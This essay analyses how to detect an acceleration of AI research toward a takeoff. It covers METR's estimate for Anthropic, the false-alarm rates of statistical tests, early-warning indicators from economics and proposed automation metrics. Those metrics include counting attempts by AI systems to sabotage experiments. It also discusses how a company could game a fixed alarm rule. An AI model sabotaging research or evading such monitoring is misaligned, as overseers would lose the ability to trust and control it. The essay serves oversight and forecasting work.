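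The ratio is so high partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. If that slope had been 0.044 instead of 0.022, the ratio would have been 3.5. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the earlier slope was unusually low because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When OpenAI solved the problem, it could use the research and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime.

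A delay like this can create a large slope break even if the pace of research doesn't change. Suppose researchers find improvements worth 10 points every year, but the company can't use them for two years. If it then applies the backlog over six months, along with the improvements found during those months, the index rises by 25 points in half a year. The measured pace goes from zero to 50 points a year.

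Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. Either measure can therefore accelerate without the other.

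Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different use for pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit does not depend on a slope, so developers would not need to choose a baseline or a breakpoint. However, Anthropic warns that such a limit could encourage developers to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

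Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

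Comparing companies could help separate the causes if they measured the same thing, but each uses its own index and tasks. They also have different amounts of compute and probably use AI for different parts of research. Google DeepMind's steady slope is evidence that heavy use of AI for coding does not automatically double progress, but it doesn't rule out a doubling at Anthropic.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

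METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but called the guess substantially uncertain. If the guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have raised the pace from 1.2 to 2.0 times the old rate, so the factor to compare with the threshold would be about 1.7, not 2.

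| Total pace relative to before | Pace without AI's contribution | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

In April, Anthropic counted only gains caused by AI. Under that rule, METR's central estimates would put the company slightly below its threshold, or at the threshold if the whole acceleration were counted instead. These calculations also assume no AI assistance in the earlier period, although Anthropic's researchers already used AI to some extent then. Accounting for that help would make the factor due to AI somewhat larger.

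In METR's account, other factors caused most of the acceleration in late 2025, and AI caused most of it by October 2026. If so, AI's contribution must have grown, and the total pace should have increased during the year unless the other factors faded as AI's contribution rose. The single straight line in METR's main analysis averages over the year, so it can't show whether the pace increased. dprkay's guess of a rise from 1.5 to 2 would fit an increasing pace, and nostalgebraist's one-time speed-up would mean a constant pace.

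The interviews provide more direct evidence about causes than the slope does. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Others pointed to hiring, which one considered the biggest factor. But if staff numbers had grown by the same percentage every year, their contribution would probably already be part of the old trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up or began to have a larger effect.

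In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In the simple labour model above, a twelvefold gain would double the pace of progress if s were 0.28, so the polls don't necessarily conflict with METR's figure. But the same gain would make progress 3.5 times as fast if s were 0.5. Without a good estimate of how much compute and other bottlenecks limit research, the polls can't confirm METR's figure.

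Data from OpenAI suggest that such bottlenecks matter. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers used coding tools about 900% more in November than in July and changed far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should give a similar boost. The comparison is weaker if Anthropic uses AI differently, or if AI helps researchers choose better experiments instead of running more of them.

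METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". For now, the acceleration it attributes to AI comes mainly from people using AI to do research faster.

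## When an alarm is useful as a warning of takeoff

An alarm is useful only if it changes what someone should do while there is still time to do it. Whether it does depends on the test's power, false positive rate and delay, how likely an acceleration seemed beforehand, and how fast AI is improving when the alarm arrives.

### How much an alarm should change the odds

Suppose an analyst runs a test in 1,000 situations, and growth has accelerated in 100 of them. A test with 80% power raises 80 correct alarms. With a 5% false positive rate, it raises 45 false alarms among the other 900. An alarm therefore increases the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 64% (80 out of 125). If growth has accelerated in 10 of the 1,000 situations, the test raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so the probability after an alarm is only 14%.

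| Power | False positive rate | 10% prior, after an alarm | 10% prior, after no alarm | 1% prior, after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% | 14% |
| 80% | 38% | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% | 6% |

The second row uses the false positive rate from Ho and colleagues' simulation, and the third is close to what an uncorrected ADF test gives on steady growth. An acceleration is still unlikely after an alarm from either test. The last row is closer to the first months of an acceleration, when a test has few new observations and little power. The absence of an alarm then lowers the probability of an acceleration only from 10% to 8%.

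The prior has to come from another source, such as a survey of forecasters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked about a tripling in the growth of effective compute over some two-year period before 2029. METR saw signs that some participants had understood the question differently, so even a carefully written survey gives only a rough prior.

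The prior must also cover the same period as the test. Suppose forecasters put the chance that an acceleration will begin in the next three years at 10%. The chance that it began in any particular six months is only about 1.7%, and an alarm from the best test in the table raises that to 21%, not the 64% that a 10% prior would give.

A real acceleration may also not be a takeoff. Suppose the prior is 10% for a takeoff, 20% for a one-time slope break and 70% for no change, and the test detects each of the first two with 80% power and has a 5% false positive rate. An alarm then makes it 87% likely that growth has sped up but only 29% likely that a takeoff has begun. More data of the same kind would help mainly by showing whether growth keeps accelerating, which takes time.

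### How much progress happens before the alarm

Suppose AI progress becomes three times as fast. A test takes three months to detect the change, and the analysts take two more months to check and publish the result. In those five months, AI advances as much as it previously would have in 15 months. A company that acted on its own data as soon as the test raised an alarm would avoid the two-month delay, but AI would still have advanced by nine months' worth of progress at the old pace.

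Whether that is too late depends on how far away the danger was. If a dangerous capability was 36 months away at the old pace, AI would reach it in 12 months at triple that pace, seven months after publication. At five times the old pace, AI would reach it about two months after publication. At ten times, AI would reach it in 3.6 months, before anyone outside the company had heard about the alarm.

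A gradual takeoff isn't necessarily easier to catch with a statistical test. In the earlier CUSUM example, growth rose each month by a tenth of its original rate, and the alarm came after about 20 months. AI improving at that pace would make the same 36 months of progress in under 19 months, so this alarm would also come too late. But a gradual takeoff does give people a year and a half to notice other evidence.

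Forethought's model of a takeoff gives an idea of how bad the timing could be in a fast one. In its examples, software efficiency doubles in about a month once AI does all the research, compared with six months before. The next table applies the same five-month delay to different paths after that first doubling:

| Time for each later doubling | Doublings in five months | Equivalent at the old pace |
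|---|---|---|
| 35% longer than the last | about 3.3 | 20 months |
| The same | 5 | 30 months |
| 11% shorter than the last | about 7 | 42 months |
| 37% shorter than the last | no limit in the model | no limit in the model |

The first and last rows use Forethought's own figures. In the last row, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and so on. The whole series adds up to about 81 days, so in practice progress would reach physical limits before a three-month test raised an alarm. That row assumes unusually strong returns to research, with each doubling of cumulative research effort doubling software efficiency three times. Forethought's best guess for a fixed stock of computers is between half a doubling and two doublings.

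A test can give useful warning of takeoff only if it detects the earlier, partial speed-up, when AI does many research tasks and people do the rest. Forethought expects such a period but warns that by the time companies notice software progress accelerating, it may be too late to start introducing safeguards.

### Weighing missed crises against false alarms

Economists have faced a similar choice with financial crises. In the late 1990s, Graciela Kaminsky, Carmen Reinhart and others developed the signals approach, in which an indicator gives a warning when it passes a chosen percentile of its own history. They judged an indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, the false positive rate divided by the power. An AI test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate has a ratio of 0.06, which rises to 0.63 if the false positive rate is 50%.

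A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a warning is worth acting on. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, therefore added the preferences of the policymaker:

loss = θ × share of crises missed + (1 − θ) × share of false alarms

The weight θ is high for a policymaker who mainly fears missing a crisis and low for one who mainly fears false alarms. The shares of missed crises and false alarms are both measured in quarters. Without an indicator, a policymaker can always assume that no crisis is coming, which gives a loss of θ, or always assume that one is, which gives a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator's usefulness is the smaller of these two losses minus the indicator's own loss.

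Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on 18 developed countries. They tried to predict, up to six quarters ahead, asset-price booms that led to at least three percentage points of lost growth over the following three years. These were the best indicators for three values of θ:

| θ | Best indicator, relative to its trend | Pre-boom quarters with a signal | False alarms | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
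| 0.2 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Global private credit | 82% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Real GDP | 99% | 63% | 0.07 |

Even the best indicators were of little use to a policymaker who cared much more about avoiding false alarms than missed events, or the reverse. Such a policymaker does nearly as well by never acting in the first case and by always taking precautions in the second.

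Many people who worry about a takeoff consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. Their preferences correspond to θ = pM / (pM + (1 − p)F), where p is the prior probability of a takeoff, M is the loss from a miss, and F is the loss from a false alarm. With a 10% prior, θ is 0.5 if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if it is 81 times as bad.

At a θ of 0.5, the test with 80% power and 5% false positives has a usefulness of 0.375, better than anything in the table. At 0.9 its usefulness is negative, because it misses a fifth of takeoffs and permanent precautions would miss none. A much more sensitive test, with 99% power and 60% false positives, would do slightly better than permanent precautions at that θ, because people could safely relax the precautions in the 40% of normal periods when it gave no alarm.

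The right alarm threshold also depends on the response. Suppose an alarm raises the probability of a takeoff from 1% to 14%. If an outside audit would prevent 20 times as much loss in a takeoff as it would cause after a false alarm, it is worthwhile at any probability above about 5%, so the alarm justifies it. A long pause in training might cause as much loss after a false alarm as it would prevent in a takeoff. It would then be worthwhile only at a probability above 50%, so the same alarm wouldn't justify it.

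The results on asset-price booms probably make the method look better than it is. Alessi and Detken chose the percentile for each indicator with hindsight, and the best of 89 indicators will look good partly by luck. The published version has a more cautious title than the draft: *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011). The boom of 2005–2007 was a better test because it wasn't part of the sample used to choose the thresholds. The credit indicator gave persistent warnings before the financial crisis, but the money indicator did not.

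A 2003 review of the signals approach found similar limits, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*. The approach could identify vulnerable countries, but it raised many false alarms and couldn't predict when a crisis would start. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* notes that a predicted crisis can also become self-fulfilling if investors act on the prediction. An AI alarm could be self-fulfilling too if it led companies to race. If companies slowed down in response, a correct alarm might later look false.

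### A fixed warning rule for AI research topics

Research topics are a distant but testable substitute for takeoffs, since hundreds of them have grown or faded. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five major AI conferences and wrote a fixed rule for predicting which topics would surge. A topic had to meet all four of these conditions:

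- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The thresholds came from 2017–2021 data. The rule was then applied to 223 topics in 2022, and a topic counted as a surge if the number of papers published on it per year had at least tripled by 2025.

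| | Surged | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 52 |
| No alarm | 11 | 141 |

The rule caught 63% of the surges (its recall, or power), but only 27% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Since 13.5% of all topics surged, an alarm doubled the probability of a surge. The rule's false positive rate was also 27%. With that rate and 63% power, its usefulness at a θ of 0.5 is 0.18, somewhat below that of the credit indicator.

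Many of the false alarms were for topics that nearly tripled. Papers on federated learning, which trains a model across many separate devices, grew 2.5-fold. The total number of papers at the conferences grew 2.3-fold over the same period, so a topic could nearly triple with only a slight increase in its share. The surges the rule missed included interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which failed the first condition because it wasn't new. An AI alarm designed around a new kind of model could similarly miss an acceleration in an old one.

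The test also wasn't completely independent of the outcomes, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four conditions after looking at five earlier surges, including large language models, which took off after 2022. The thresholds came from older data, but knowledge of later events may have influenced the choice of conditions. They also applied the rule to 2025 data and published topics to watch in 2026–2028, so a cleaner test is now under way.

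Even better rules may miss some takeoffs. *BackTrend* (2026) looked back at 25 mature research topics for earlier, less visible lines of work that had grown exponentially and then continued to rise. It found 66 such signals across 18 topics and none for the other seven. More searching didn't seem to help, as twelve variations of the search still found nothing for the most doubtful topic. If more than a quarter of established topics left no measurable early signal, a takeoff might not leave one either.

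### Earlier signals from inside AI companies

Benchmark scores and revenue respond only after researchers have built a better model. Signals from earlier in the research process could shorten this delay, because AI has to do more of the research before it can speed up the results.

OpenAI has published some figures of this kind. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gear Live (2026), the median researcher using coding agents was spending over $600 a day on AI in mid-August, and the top tenth were spending over $7,000. OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Gear Live pointed out that OpenAI had itself set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and graded the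 result.

If the agents' three extra days of work for each human day were all as valuable as people's work, research labour would be about 4.1 times as large, but AI progress would be only about 1.5 to 2 times as fast in the simple labour model used for Anthropic. The agents' work is probably less valuable than people's, because OpenAI's definition of an intern covers only well-defined tasks under human direction. Activity can also rise without speeding up research much. For example, OpenAI's researchers used far more AI from July to November, but the number of experiments per researcher barely grew.

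The share of research tasks that AI can do is a more direct measure, but research speed does not rise in proportion to it. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research is then twice as fast at 50%, 10 times as fast at 90% and 20 times as fast at 95%. The step from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, just as the step from zero to 50% does, though it looks much smaller on a chart. An analyst should therefore use a logarithmic scale to plot the share that people still do, so that each halving covers the same distance.

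*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about bottlenecks. AI might do nearly all research tasks without speeding up progress much, because one remaining human task limits the pace. When AI takes over that task, progress could accelerate dramatically with hardly any change in the metrics.

They propose 14 metrics and recommend using them in combination. Five of them could help to detect an acceleration or explain its cause:

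| Metric | Possible sign that AI is speeding up research | Other reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A large, sustained fall | Better data or larger training runs |
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more time directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Use of compute | More for AI agents inside the company, relative to customers | Changes in customer demand |
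| Compute's share of research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs or more expensive chips |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Funding or the job market |

The number of researchers could even rise as AI takes over more work, because people become more valuable as long as AI can't do the remaining tasks. Other metrics track whether people can still oversee the research, for example by counting defects in AI's work and attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments. These metrics matter for deciding how to respond to an alarm, since an acceleration is more dangerous if oversight is getting worse.

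Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag behind automation, and that companies might understate how much work AI does because they fear government intervention. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals, and that outside organisations check some of the figures. That would address some of the secrecy that made METR's assessment of Anthropic hard for readers to verify.

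Several weak signals together can be stronger evidence than one good test. Suppose a benchmark test has 80% power and a 38% false positive rate, and a measure of internal compute use has 70% power and a 20% false positive rate. An alarm from the first raises a 10% prior probability of takeoff to 19%. If both give an alarm, the probability is 45%, but only if their errors are independent. They may not be, because a company that buys a lot of new chips could improve its models and increase its internal AI use for a while without any feedback loop, which could set off both alarms falsely.

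Forethought proposes that companies continually measure software progress and share the results with trusted third parties. Companies would also track how much AI raises their staff's productivity, and test whether each new model can do AI research, both before training it and before deploying it. They would commit in advance not to let software progress exceed a set pace, for example five times the recent one, unless they had strong security, methods for controlling their models, and outside approval for major decisions.

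Forethought also recommends a buffer below the limit, and this buffer would need to be large. Suppose a company takes five months to detect that it has reached a certain pace and act on it. To act before the pace reaches five times the old one, the company must set its alarm at 3.7 times the old pace if the pace doubles every year, or at 2.1 times if it doubles every four months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic had nearly reached 2.1 times in October 2026.

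### Should an alarm trigger a fixed response?

A company could decide in advance exactly which data, test and threshold it will use, and what it will do if the test raises an alarm. The main benefit is that the company couldn't easily explain the result away. Most of Anthropic's slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview were above two, but the company judged that AI hadn't caused the gains. That judgment may have been right, though the people who made it had a commercial interest in the answer. A fixed rule, such as Khanbayov and Kurban's, also has a measurable record, including a false positive rate, which is hard to calculate for an executive's judgment.

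Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a particularly strict version, with automatic shutdown if measured growth crosses a threshold. They estimate an exponent p from how fast the rate of improvement rises with capability. If p stays above one, capability in their model reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Ord's equation with r above one.

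The exponent p depends on where the capability scale has its zero. An index that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 has gains of 1, 2 and 4, each equal to the level before it, so p is one. Adding 10 points to every score gives 11, 12, 14, 18. The gains are the same but start from higher levels, and p becomes nearly 6. Jafari and colleagues fix the zero by convention, so whether their rule shuts down a company could depend on that convention. Even with an agreed scale, the rule would have to estimate how a noisy growth rate is changing, which takes a lot of data.

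False alarms also do more harm when the response is automatic. If ten companies each had a rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and the errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one company shut down by mistake in the first year. After one or two mistakes, companies would probably demand a weaker rule.

A fixed rule is also easier to game than a broad investigation. A company close to the threshold could delay testing a model, leave out a benchmark, or build a model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at the tasks in the index. Independent testing would make this harder, but not impossible. Even without cheating, a rule based on one benchmark can stop working when models become too capable for the benchmark to measure, as happened with METR's first task suites.

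Like any test on a slope, the rule can't identify the cause of a change in growth. The same alarm could come from a large purchase of chips, which might need no special response, or from a feedback loop, which might need an immediate one.

These objections are strong against an automatic shutdown but weaker against an automatic investigation, which does much less harm when the alarm is false. The company could agree in advance that an alarm gives outside reviewers access to its data, and that it will not train a much stronger model until they report. Without the second commitment, much of the warning time would pass during the investigation. METR's work on Anthropic took about eleven weeks. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in about five months.
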